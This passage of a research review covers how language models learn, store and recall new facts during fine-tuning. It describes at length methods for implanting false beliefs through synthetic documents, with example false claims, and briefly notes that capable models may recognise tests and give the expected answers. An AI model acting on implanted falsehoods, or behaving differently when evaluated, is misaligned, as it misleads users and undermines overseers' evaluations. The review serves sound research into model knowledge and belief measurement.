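Zucchet and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend. When they trained a model on one group of invented people after another, each new group became easier to learn, until the falling learning rate slowed learning. They attribute the improvement to better attention patterns. The two results may describe different stages of training, because Kim and colleagues also report that learning improves at first and declines only after roughly the first 15% of OLMo's pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues' model was far smaller and trained on much less text, so it may never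 have reached the stage where learning gets harder.

### Missing background knowledge

A model might also fail to learn a fact because it lacks the concepts that the fact depends on. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among training examples that models still got wrong after fine-tuning. They turned each training example into a multiple-choice question and asked the fine-tuned model that question several times. They counted an example as unlearned if fewer than 20% of the answers were correct. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of training examples were unlearned.

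The test detects persistent errors better than missing knowledge. With five attempts, the 20% limit means that an example counts as not learned only if every answer is wrong. With four options, as in Xue and colleagues' example, a model that guesses at random gets at least one of five answers right 76% of the time, so most examples about which the model had learned nothing would pass as learned.

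To find facts that the base model lacked, they extracted triples from the unlearned examples and questioned the base model about them. They classed a triple as missing if fewer than 20% of ten answers were correct and accuracy was also below 10% when they kept the most confident of five answers. They attributed 18.7% of the failures to missing knowledge, 17.4% to the model forgetting examples from early in the training, 14.6% to too little training, 14.1% to contradictions within the training data and 13.2% to conflicts with what the model had learned in pretraining. The remaining 22% have no assigned cause.

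Xue and colleagues then tried to fill the gaps. For each missing entity, they collected about 20 documents of background information, mixed them with four times as much general text, and continued pretraining on the mixture before fine-tuning again. They tested this on medical, legal, technical and financial questions. Two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning covered between 62.5% and 68.1% of the gaps, and extending it to ten epochs added less than 2 percentage points. The extra pretraining raised coverage by 15 to 18 points, to between 80.5% and 83.6%.

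The repair worked for many of the missing facts, but the reason isn't certain. Xue and colleagues looked for general explanations and avoided copying the unlearned examples into the new documents. Still, 20 documents about an entity could easily state the fact, so the model may have just seen it more often and in more wordings. A fairer comparison would give another model the same amount of extra pretraining on unrelated text. In OLMo 2, the added pretraining also lowered scores on general benchmarks.

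They attribute a certain "unlearnability" to the remaining gaps because extra epochs helped so little. But ordinary fine-tuning had already filled about two thirds of the gaps in two epochs, and the PaLM experiment showed that ten epochs is a short run for unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues also showed, using invented places, that a model can memorise a simple pair without background knowledge. Background knowledge probably matters more for exam questions in medicine or law, where recognising the answer among the options requires understanding it.

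### Is there enough room in the weights?

A model with a fixed number of weights can store a limited amount of information, and researchers have roughly measured that limit. The information in a fact depends on how many answers were possible. Choosing one of N equally likely answers takes log₂ N bits, so a field of study picked from 100 takes 6.6 bits and a birth date picked from 67,200 takes 16.

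Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people and calculated how many bits the models must have stored to reach their accuracy. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store all the facts in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

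Morris and colleagues later used random sequences to measure a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. In a similar test, Tan and colleagues found 3.95 bits when they fine-tuned all the weights of a small model, while LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter in that model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the estimates of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Morris and colleagues into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

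These figures make it possible to check whether the model of Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi had enough room for its 800 medical codes. The catalogue has 18,961 terms, each with its own code. Picking the right code for one term takes

log₂ 18,961 ≈ 14.2 bits,

so 800 codes take about 11,400 bits. This assumes that the model already has a list of valid codes. If it had to learn all seven digits of every code from nothing, the total would still be only about 18,600 bits.

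LoRA adds r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters to each matrix, where r is the rank and d_in and d_out are the matrix's input and output sizes. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used rank 64 on every linear layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which adds about 168 million parameters. At 2 bits each, these could hold about 336 million bits, almost 30,000 times what the codes require. Even rank 1, with 2.6 million parameters, could hold several hundred times what the codes require.

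The capacity estimates come from much smaller models trained for a very long time, so they may not carry over exactly. But they would have to be too high by a factor of tens of thousands before a lack of capacity could explain why 28% of the codes remained unlearned.

Capacity becomes a limit with enough data. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that LoRA eventually stops absorbing new facts, and that a higher rank lets it absorb more before it stops. Even whole models may be too small for very large collections of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 epochs.

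### Why repetition matters even when there is room

Tan and colleagues also hid 36 random eight-digit identifiers in a fine-tuning dataset, as answers to questions such as what a certain user's code is. Each identifier contains 26.4 bits, so all 36 contain about 950. The LoRA matrices had 2.2 million parameters, enough to store millions of bits. Training made three passes through the data. The last column is only a rough average, calculated from the bits still missing.

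| Times the model saw an identifier | Bits stored, out of 26.4 | Implied probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 12 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 48 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

After three exposures, the model gave the correct identifier more than 20 times the probability of a random guess, but it would still almost never have produced it. Someone checking only the model's answers would have seen no progress, which may partly explain why unknown facts seem to go unlearned for many epochs and then appear fairly suddenly.

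How many repetitions a fact needs also depends on the rest of the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much useless text. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored one-twentieth as much about the people as they did without the extra text. With 1,000 appearances, the reduction was only 1.3-fold. Putting a special marker in front of every useful passage cut the 20-fold reduction to twofold, because the models learned which text was useful to store. The slower learning that Pletenev and colleagues saw after adding known facts may be a similar effect.

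How much a model stores also depends on which weights are trained. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, LoRA on the feed-forward layers stored about 2.3 bits per trainable parameter. On the attention layers it stored 0.5 bits at one learning rate and nothing at a higher one. This is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' poor result when they trained only the attention parts.

### Three meanings of "unlearnable"

People who call a fact unlearnable may mean that a model can't infer it from other knowledge, that the model didn't learn it within a certain training budget, or that no amount of training could make the model store it.

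The medical codes are a clear case of facts that a model can't infer. Pericharla and colleagues expect practice on some gene symbols, which are more like words, to help with others, but they expect no such benefit for arbitrary codes. A model can still learn such facts, but only if the training text states them.

Models often fail to learn facts within a given training budget, and nearly all the evidence for "unlearnable" facts is of this kind. The unlearned medical codes are an example, since the model was still learning more of them when training stopped. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used an initial learning rate of 0.00001. With a rate 100 times as high, Pletenev and colleagues taught the same model nearly all of their unknown facts in half as many epochs. Their facts may have been easier than seven-digit codes, but the comparison suggests that a higher learning rate is worth trying before concluding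 that the remaining codes can't be learned.

Tan and colleagues also repeated the test with hidden identifiers using reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and training reinforces the correct ones. The model learned none of the identifiers this way, because it never sampled a correct one and so never received a reward. Ordinary fine-tuning stored 60% of the bits. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, use "unlearnable" differently, for mathematics problems on which a model doesn't improve under reinforcement learning even though some of its attempts are correct and rewarded.

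There is no good evidence that some facts are impossible to store through training, and results with random sequences are strong evidence against the idea. Random sequences are as arbitrary as a fact can be, and each contains about 50 times as much information as one of the medical codes. Yet a rank-1 LoRA stored 98% of the information in 800 of them within 2,000 steps.

Some methods do face real barriers. AlphaEdit can't write a fact if the subject's key lies entirely within the directions it protects. In the untrained model that Tan and colleagues tested, the frozen output layer kept the probability of every token below about 2%, no matter how they trained the LoRA matrices. Changing the method removes both barriers. In the untrained model, training the one number that scales the outputs was enough.

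A set of facts can also be too large for the weights available to store it. Tan and colleagues increased the rank-1 LoRA's training set from 800 random sequences to 6,400, or about 8 bits per trainable parameter. After 16,000 steps, the LoRA had stored nothing measurable, even though the individual sequences were no harder than before.

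## Is a missing fact harder to write than a contradicted one?

A missing fact about a familiar subject is usually easier to write into a model than one that contradicts basic knowledge. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because a model may already find a statement plausible before being trained on it. But in one large comparison, the share of changed answers that models learned from fine-tuning was about twice the share of new facts they learned.

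Teaching a model a fact that contradicts its pretraining data requires weakening what it has already learned. For an inverse cube law of gravity, that includes the inverse square law and everything the model has learned that depends on it, such as the orbits of planets. But the model has also learned what gravity is and which questions involve it, and training can build on that. A missing fact, such as one about an invented town, has no competing fact to weaken, but it also has little existing knowledge to connect to.

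### Synthetic document finetuning

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared these cases in the most detail in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 claims, one at a time, mainly into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Class | Claims | Example | What pretraining contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | A revolt against Syria's Assad regime in December 2024 was quickly crushed | Neither the claim nor the true outcome |
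| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 | A different account of a recent event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that plainly contradicts the claim |

Their main method was synthetic document finetuning (SDF). It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then proposes specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens per claim.

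Slocum and colleagues mixed the synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained the model with LoRA to predict the next token, as in pretraining. They also put a short tag in front of each synthetic document and left the tag out of the training loss. The web texts and the tag make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated answers.

They compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, a model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each claim, and they used the most effective one. AlphaEdit needs a subject, an old object and a new one, so they split each description into single-sentence claims of that form. AlphaEdit is poorly suited to this task because it was built to change single associations rather than to add a whole story. But writing more edits for each claim did not consistently improve its results.

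### Three tests of an implanted claim

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" for how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They measured it in three ways.

The test of generality measures whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. One egregious claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. A second language model judged whether each response matched the false claim or the truth.

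To test robustness, they told the model it had just been trained on a false claim and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

The last test examines the model's internal representations with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to label a statement true or false. Slocum and colleagues trained one kind of probe on ordinary facts. They trained a stricter kind, the adversarial probe, on implanted claims as well, so that it could use any consistent difference between false implanted claims and true statements.

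| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the claim in tasks and estimates | Generally works, less so for egregious claims | Mostly fails | Generally works, less so for egregious claims |
| Instruction to answer from common sense | Large drop in agreement | Fails | Small drop |
| Four-turn debate | Model often gives up the claim | Fails | Model usually keeps the claim, except some egregious ones |
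| Ordinary probe | Reads most claims as true, except egregious ones | Poor | Reads most claims as true, except egregious ones |
| Adversarial probe | Detects the claims as false | Detects the claims as false | Misses all 5 after-cutoff and 3 of 5 before-cutoff claims |

With SDF, the results clearly depended on how plausible the claim was. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When the claim was more plausible, the model usually failed to find the error in such a text.

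Egregious claims also needed more documents. For most claims, agreement appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but agreement with egregious claims kept rising beyond that. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, with the same number of training steps. This made little difference to agreement with the plausible claims, but agreement with one egregious claim, about a programming convention, fell from 80% to 50%.

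A warning at the top of every document that its contents were false had a similar effect, reducing agreement with egregious claims but making little or no difference to the others. So a claim is harder to implant when it strongly conflicts with the model's existing knowledge, but training can implant a more plausible claim even from documents labelled as false.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, none about events after its training cutoff, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce the model's agreement with the claims, and it changed its position while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

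### Why the after-cutoff results prove little

After-cutoff claims are the only ones in this set that are missing from the pretraining data rather than contradicted by it. They appear to be the easiest class to add, but the unedited model's answers already agreed with many of them. Slocum and colleagues picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and wrote versions in which those events did not happen. A model trained on text about decades of Assad rule will probably rate a failed revolt as more likely than a successful one. High agreement after training can therefore reflect what the model would have answered without it.

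The model also often declined to answer because the event was after its knowledge cutoff. The unedited model did so about 50% of the time on open-ended questions, and the SDF model about 20%. The reported scores cover only the questions that a model answered, which makes them hard to compare. Suppose the unedited model answers 50 of 100 questions and agrees with the claim in 40, while the SDF model answers 80 and agrees in 72. The score rises only from 80% to 90%, although the number of agreeing answers nearly doubles.

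The scores could thus hide some real learning. Fewer refusals are not good evidence of learning either, because training on documents about recent events may just make the model more willing to discuss them. A better test would train one model on the claim and another on its opposite. If each model then gave the answer it was trained on, the initial guess could not explain both results.

A smaller study, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, shows the same problem. It used a probe to measure how true a statement looks inside Llama 3 8B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The claim that a new dwarf planet had been discovered in 2024 scored 0.85 before any training on it, and SDF raised it to 0.94. The false cake-baking advice rose from 0.09 to 0.47, a much larger gain, but its final score was still about half that of the planet claim.

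This also makes the adversarial probe's failure on after-cutoff claims weaker evidence that the model learned them. A probe may be unable to tell a plausible, unseen claim from a true one even if the model has learned little about the unseen claim.

Slocum and colleagues found that the unedited model's probabilities predict the outcome. They gave the model a choice between the implanted claim and the truth and measured the probability of each. The relative probability of the implanted claim accounted for about 60% of the variation in most test scores after SDF. A very low value means that the model assigns the truth a much higher probability than the implanted claim, which "perplexingness" alone doesn't measure.

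Some of the 60% is expected, because a claim that starts with high agreement can end with high agreement even if training adds little. The figure also covers all 24 claims, so it mostly reflects differences among contradicted claims. None of the five after-cutoff claims is mainly about an invented person or place, so the study does not test whether a fact is harder to implant when the model lacks supporting knowledge.

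### Which fabricated facts last

Contradicting common knowledge does not necessarily make a fact easier to forget. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted five absurd claims into PaLM-8B while fine-tuning it on ordinary instructions. One was that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago on a "space toilet". Each claim contained four to six unusual keywords, and the researchers measured whether the model predicted these words from the preceding text.

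Every claim had two other versions with the same keywords. The mundane version used them sensibly, for example in a text about how mammals originated on Earth and how far away Uranus is. The jumbled version put the words of the absurd claim in random order.

After up to 200 differently worded presentations, the model retained the absurd claims for at least 10,000 further training steps without being shown them again. After only ten presentations, it could still predict some of the keywords 10,000 steps later. It forgot the mundane and jumbled versions much faster. Sun and colleagues describe this as a sweet spot in novelty, between text that agrees with the model's existing knowledge and text that makes no sense.

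Surprise alone can't explain the result, because the keywords in jumbled text are also hard to predict. An absurd claim still has a subject and a coherent structure, which may help the model store it.

However, many of the mundane versions only describe an ordinary scene, such as sheep on a farm, or restate common knowledge, so they are not missing facts in the usual sense. The experiment therefore shows that a contradicted claim can outlast a text that agrees with existing knowledge, but it doesn't compare the claim with a new fact that contradicts nothing the model has learned. The sample is also small, at five claims.

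The later training was also unlikely to correct the claims. Sun and colleagues found that the weight changes from learning a claim were almost at right angles to those from the ordinary fine-tuning (cosine similarity 0.003). The instructions presumably contained little about where mammals come from. Training on biology textbooks might have removed the claim about Uranus much sooner.

The stored claims depended on relatively few weights. Keeping only the largest 10% of the weight changes preserved a claim, while removing the largest 20% erased it.

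### Changed answers and new facts in multimodal models

Fu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the two cases separately in models that take both images and text. Of the 25,792 facts in their benchmark, *MMKU-Bench*, about 52% are updates and 48% are unknown facts.

The updates are based on questions about images that both test models had answered correctly. GPT-4o generated a completely different answer to each question. The unknown facts concern entities that appear in a November 2025 copy of Wikipedia but not in one from February 2025. The unedited models answered about 5% of the questions about these facts correctly. The table gives the share of correct answers after each method for InternVL2.5-8B.

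| Method | Updated facts | Unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text in the prompt | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 35.2% | 17.4% |
| LoRA | 29.5% | 12.7% |
| WISE | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| GRACE | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The knowledge-editing methods WISE and GRACE did poorly here on both updated and unknown facts. With fine-tuning, the model learned about twice as large a share of the updated facts as of the unknown ones. The other model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showed the same pattern, learning 38.4% of the updated facts and 18.2% of the unknown ones when all its weights were fine-tuned.

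Fu and colleagues suggest that updates are easier to learn because the model can build on information it already has about the subject. But models scored higher on unknown facts than on updates when the correct text was in the prompt, which removed the need to learn anything, and on multiple-choice questions, where the old answer can be a strong distractor. Prior knowledge therefore seems to help a model learn a new answer but interfere when the old and new answers compete directly.

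Fine-tuning was much better at removing old answers than at teaching new ones. Before fine-tuning, InternVL could give the old answer to every question about updates. Afterward, it gave the old answer to only 5.5% of them, and at least 59% of its responses contained neither the old answer nor the new one.

The two sets differ in other ways, so the gap can't all be due to prior knowledge. The updates are mainly about subjects such as plants and birds, while many of the unknown facts are about celebrities, films and sports. The training and test images are also different. A model may recognise a familiar bird in a new photograph, but it has to learn both the face and the fact for a person it has never seen. A low score on unknown facts may therefore partly reflect a failure to recognise the subject.

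Updating facts also damaged the model's general abilities more than adding unknown ones did. On MME, a broad test of multimodal skills, InternVL scored 1,688 before fine-tuning, 1,091 after learning the unknown facts and 499 after learning the updates.

### Facts that a model believes only from the prompt

SDF needs a separate training run for each claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to treat any fact in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF.

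Sutradhar and Roger generated roughly 10,000 false facts in the same four classes that Slocum and colleagues used, and 200 to 500 documents about each fact. They trained the model with a fact in its prompt, followed by a document that treated the fact as true. They then put new facts in the prompt and measured the "belief rate", the share of responses that acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source.

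Qwen3-8B's belief rate on simple questions was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When it had to give consequences or rough estimates, the model used contradicted facts nearly as often as models trained separately on each fact, but it held on to them less well when a user challenged its answers.

After-cutoff facts were the exception on all these tests. The model fell short of separate SDF training on them because it attributed them to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model had no earlier information about the events, so the prompt was the obvious source.

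This doesn't necessarily contradict MMKU-Bench, where unknown facts did better than updates when the prompt supplied them, because the two studies score different things. An answer that includes "according to the information provided" and uses the fact correctly can pass in MMKU-Bench but fails Sutradhar and Roger's test. A model may easily use a missing fact from the prompt, yet it may still be hard to make the model treat that fact as its own knowledge.

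### Can behaviour show what a model believes?

Most of these tests infer what a model believes from what it says, which can mislead. The blog post *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* describes an experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B was given a false claim about honey in its prompt and told to pretend that it was true. The model scored 100% on all four question-based tests from an earlier study of SDF. It was clearly following an instruction, so a high score on those tests can't distinguish belief from role-play. Fine-tuning might also work by teaching a model to pretend.

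Slocum and colleagues tested this role-play explanation. In their study, a model told to pretend also did well on plain questions, but it did poorly when it was told to scrutinise its reasoning as well. The SDF model did much better under the same instruction. In situations they created where acting on the claim would cause real harm, the pretending model went along with subtle and before-cutoff claims much less often than the SDF model did. This is evidence that the SDF model was not simply role-playing for those classes of claim.

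The blog post had tried a similar test with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink. Every method scored low, including SDF with 10,000 documents. The author's main guess was that the model had not trained enough. A researcher with SDF experience pointed out in a reply that the model had also done badly on plain questions about bleach, and suspected that some of the training documents contradicted the claim. The researcher suggested using claims, such as that uranium is lighter than air, that are harmless on their own and become dangerous only in combination with something else.

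A more capable model is harder to test because it may recognise the test and give the expected answer. A stricter test would teach a model 100 false facts, then use 50 of them to train it to tell true facts from false ones. If the model could then identify the other 50 as false, it must have kept some usable information about which facts were false. The second stage of training matters because an ordinary question might not lead the model to use that information.

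Slocum and colleagues applied a similar idea to a model's internal states, using adversarial probes that were each trained on 59 topics and tested on one other. But the probes were simple linear classifiers and the model was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so training a whole model to make the distinction might reveal more.

Sutradhar and Roger had used reinforcement learning to discourage the model from citing the prompt, so they no longer fully trusted its answers and also examined its internal state. They used a Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a middle layer's state makes the model more likely to output, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact in the prompt, but not in the models with prompt-conditioned training. This suggests that the trained models don't internally mark the facts as false, though a model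 could represent doubt in a form that the word count misses.

Even the stricter test may not show whether a model has learned a missing fact. A model that never learned the real result of an election may be unable to identify a false one, even if it has absorbed little or nothing from the training documents. Passing the test would show that the model has no detectable knowledge that the claim is false, which was already true before anyone tried to teach it the claim.

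## Can the model recall a new fact when the question is worded differently?

A fine-tuned model often can't recall a new fact when the question is worded differently. It may complete its training sentence almost every time but fail when the same request ends in a colon instead of "is". In the best-studied cases, the weights contain the fact, but the model doesn't retrieve it when given the new wording. The evidence comes mainly from small models and invented facts, and wording seems to matter much less for facts learned in pretraining.

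### Teaching the form of the request first

A model that fails on a reworded question may have learned the fact only weakly, or it may know the fact well but be unable to recall it from that wording. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the fact and its wording together, so these explanations are hard to tell apart. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated them by training in two stages.

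One experiment used 2,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals and two copies of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. In the first stage, both copies were trained on the same 1,000 pairs. One copy's training text contained only statements ("The capital of X is Y."). The other's presented each pair in five forms: the statement, a label with a colon ("Capital of X: Y."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and an instruction to name the capital. Both copies were trained on the same total amount of text.

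In the second stage, both copies trained on the same text, which gave each of the other 1,000 pairs about 11 times, always as a statement. Any difference in how well the copies recall these new capitals must therefore come from the first stage. The table shows exact answers for 300 of the new capitals, averaged over eight runs.

| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
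|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Both copies learned the new statements equally well, and the probabilities they assigned to the correct answer did not detectably differ. When prompted with the list form "- Capital of X:", the first copy never gave the capital, while the second nearly always did. The first copy still scored 0.0% in every run after four times as much second-stage training (4,800 updates instead of 1,200).

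The list form closely resembles the label from the first stage, with only a dash added in front. Two requests, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any first-stage form, and the model continued to do poorly on both. Its results on one paraphrase got worse. The first stage seems to have taught the model to recall facts in certain forms and close variants of them, rather than under any wording.

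The model did not need any particular facts to learn these forms. When Jang and colleagues paired every country in the first stage with another country's capital, recall of the new capitals in the list form still rose to 63.9%. Training on currencies in the first stage raised it to 90.0%. Writing some of the new facts in the five forms during the second stage also helped. List-form recall of the other new facts rose to 38.1% when 5% were written this way, and to 74.4% when 20% were. Paraphrasing 5% as ordinary statements instead gave only 0.3%, so varied training examples help here only if they include forms other than ordinary statements.

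Recall depended mostly on the last few words of the request. When the list form ended in "is" instead of a colon, the first copy's recall rose from 0.0% to 94.8%. Of the 16 wordings chosen in advance, one was the list form, which doesn't end in the same token as the training sentence. Among the other 15, recall averaged 2% for wordings that shared only their last token with the training sentence, and 42%, 59% and 97% for those that shared the last two, three and four. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request made little difference.

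### Changing the internal state before the answer

Jang and colleagues tested whether the first copy had stored the capitals it failed to give. They gave it the list form but, in one early layer, replaced the internal state at the last token of the request with the one that the ordinary statement produces. The model predicts the answer from this last token. Among capitals that the model could recall from the statement, the replacement raised recall in the list form from 0.0% to 96.3%. Putting the list form's state into the statement cut recall from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the list form's state with a random one of the same size did not restore any recall.

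A state taken from a statement about the same country might already contain the answer. Jang and colleagues therefore also took states from requests about other countries, which restored 95.1%, and from requests about currencies, which restored 94.6%. These states contain no information about the missing capital. The country's name was still in the prompt, so the model must have used it to retrieve the answer from its weights. The model had therefore stored the fact but failed to recall it when the request was in list form.

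In the early layers, replacing the state has much the same effect as changing the colon to "is". At layer 4, even the state from "The weather today is" restored 73.4%. At layer 6 it restored only 1.8%, while states from requests about other countries still restored 70.1%, so the state at that layer contains information about more than the final word. The results at both layers still support the conclusion that the fact was stored, because neither replacement supplies the capital.

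The same state also matters while the model is learning. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues left the second-stage sentences unchanged but shifted the state before each answer towards the states that the other forms produce. They removed the shift before testing. Training with the shift raised recall after "The capital of X:" from 2.4% to 94.3%, although the model had never seen the new capitals in that form. Training with a random shift gave 10.0%.

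### How far the result extends

The contrast also appeared in three larger models. In the list form, first-stage training in five forms raised recall from 4.0% to 99.7% in Pythia-1.4B, from 4.8% to 99.7% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 60.3% to 99.7% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. These are still small models, and none had instruction training, which exposes a model to many kinds of request. Qwen's 60.3% suggests that pretraining alone can provide some of the benefit of training in five forms. A current chat assistant may therefore behave more like the copy trained on five forms, but the experiment doesn't test this.

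Calderon and colleagues found that wording had no significant effect on recall of facts learned in pretraining. They compared questions that stayed close to the source text with more natural rewordings, in 104 statistical tests covering 13 models. Pretraining text often states a fact in several ways, which may explain the difference from newly added facts. Their rewordings were also milder, since both versions were ordinary questions.

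The direction of the question affected recall. Among the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it recalled 82.9% when asked for the object and 74% when asked for the subject. With multiple-choice options, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models could recognise answers that they had trouble producing.

### Recognising a fact before producing it

*The Future of Facts* shows that this gap can appear while a model is learning a fact. The researchers invented 150 facts (for example, that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari) and wrote ten training sentences for each. They fine-tuned all the weights of eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

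After every pass through the sentences, each model had to answer an open question and judge proposed answers, accepting the right one and rejecting a wrong one. The training text contained only statements, with no examples of either task. To reduce the effect of any tendency to agree, each model was asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

All eight models learned to judge the answers before they could produce them. For a time, a model could judge well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. The gap usually closed with more training, but it remained in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss fell steadily throughout and did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

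This order makes sense, because judging a name requires less than producing it. A model can accept the right name if it gives that name a slightly higher probability than a wrong one, but to produce the name, it has to give each token in turn a higher probability than every alternative. When the models were then trained on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

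*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar split after fine-tuning on a specialised domain. The share of exact answers to open questions in TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly. This comparison is less direct because the benchmarks cover different facts.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

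Nobody outside the companies can control the training data of the largest commercial models, so *The Future of Facts* uses three kinds of record from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models had to produce each value, accept the true one, and reject an altered one. For example, an altered index value differed from the true one by up to 2%.

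The results generally followed the order seen in the small models. For the least-covered events, the models could neither produce nor judge the values. With more coverage they could judge them, and with still more they could do both. They could do both for earlier years of the S&P 500 than of basketball, and for no years of the lottery.

The average scores are weaker evidence than they look, because guessing helps with judgement but hardly at all with production. GPT-5.4 produced 45% of the values and judged 73% correctly. A model that had learned 45% of the values and tossed a coin for the rest would judge

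45% + 55%/2 = 72.5%

correctly. For the largest Gemini model, which produced 65% and judged 83% correctly, the same calculation gives 82.5%. Basketball games from around 2013 provide better evidence. GPT-5.4 produced 50% of those scores, accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. Its average judgement score of 84% is clearly above the 75% expected from guessing.

### Accepting both the old answer and the new one

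*The Future of Facts* also tested updates to its invented facts. After a model learned a fact, the researchers replaced the answer in all ten sentences and continued training. The model soon stopped producing the old answer and gave the new one. But when asked to judge the two answers, it accepted both. The new sentences contained no statement that the old answer was wrong, and real news often omits this too.

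Accepting two answers is a mistake when only one can be right. For example, only one song can hold a given place in the American Billboard chart in a given week, whereas a disease can have two cures. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the place a week earlier or later. The effect faded as the distance approached five weeks. The models may be confusing dates, so this is weaker evidence of leftover answers than the controlled experiment.

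Testing only with open-ended questions can make an update look more complete than it is. In the multimodal experiment with updated facts, the model almost never gave the old answers after fine-tuning, but it might still accept an old answer if a user proposed it.

### Facts learned from a passage

New facts usually come in articles rather than separate sentences. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to predict passages token by token, then asked about the facts in order of appearance. Answers about later facts were worse, and their overlap with the correct answers was up to 56% lower for facts after the sixth than for the first.

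They then put the original text up to the fact before the question, leaving out the answer. This restored most of the lost probability of the correct answer. Their explanation is that training ties the answer to everything that precedes it in the passage, most of which is missing from a short question.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this can happen in a very simple model after one training step. Suppose the model attends equally to a person's name and to an incidental word from an earlier sentence. It already links the name to an old answer with strength 0.71. A training step of size 0.8 links each word to the new answer with strength 0.57. Each word has a weight of 0.71 when both are present, and the name has a weight of 1 when it stands alone.

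| Words in the prompt | Score of the new answer | Score of the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name and incidental word | 0.71 × 0.57 + 0.71 × 0.57 ≈ 0.80 | 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50 |
| Name only | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The model gives the new answer only when the incidental word is present. The proof shows how this problem can arise but doesn't predict how large it will be, because real training has many steps and many words.

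Two obvious remedies did not work. Splitting the passage into sentences slightly improved recall of later facts but harmed recall of the first ones, perhaps because words like "he" no longer referred to anyone. Paraphrasing the whole passage lowered recall at every position. Zhou and colleagues' method, COIN, penalises the model when its prediction from the last few tokens differs from its prediction from the whole preceding text. Recall fell by 41.8% from the earliest to the latest facts with ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 22.9% with COIN.

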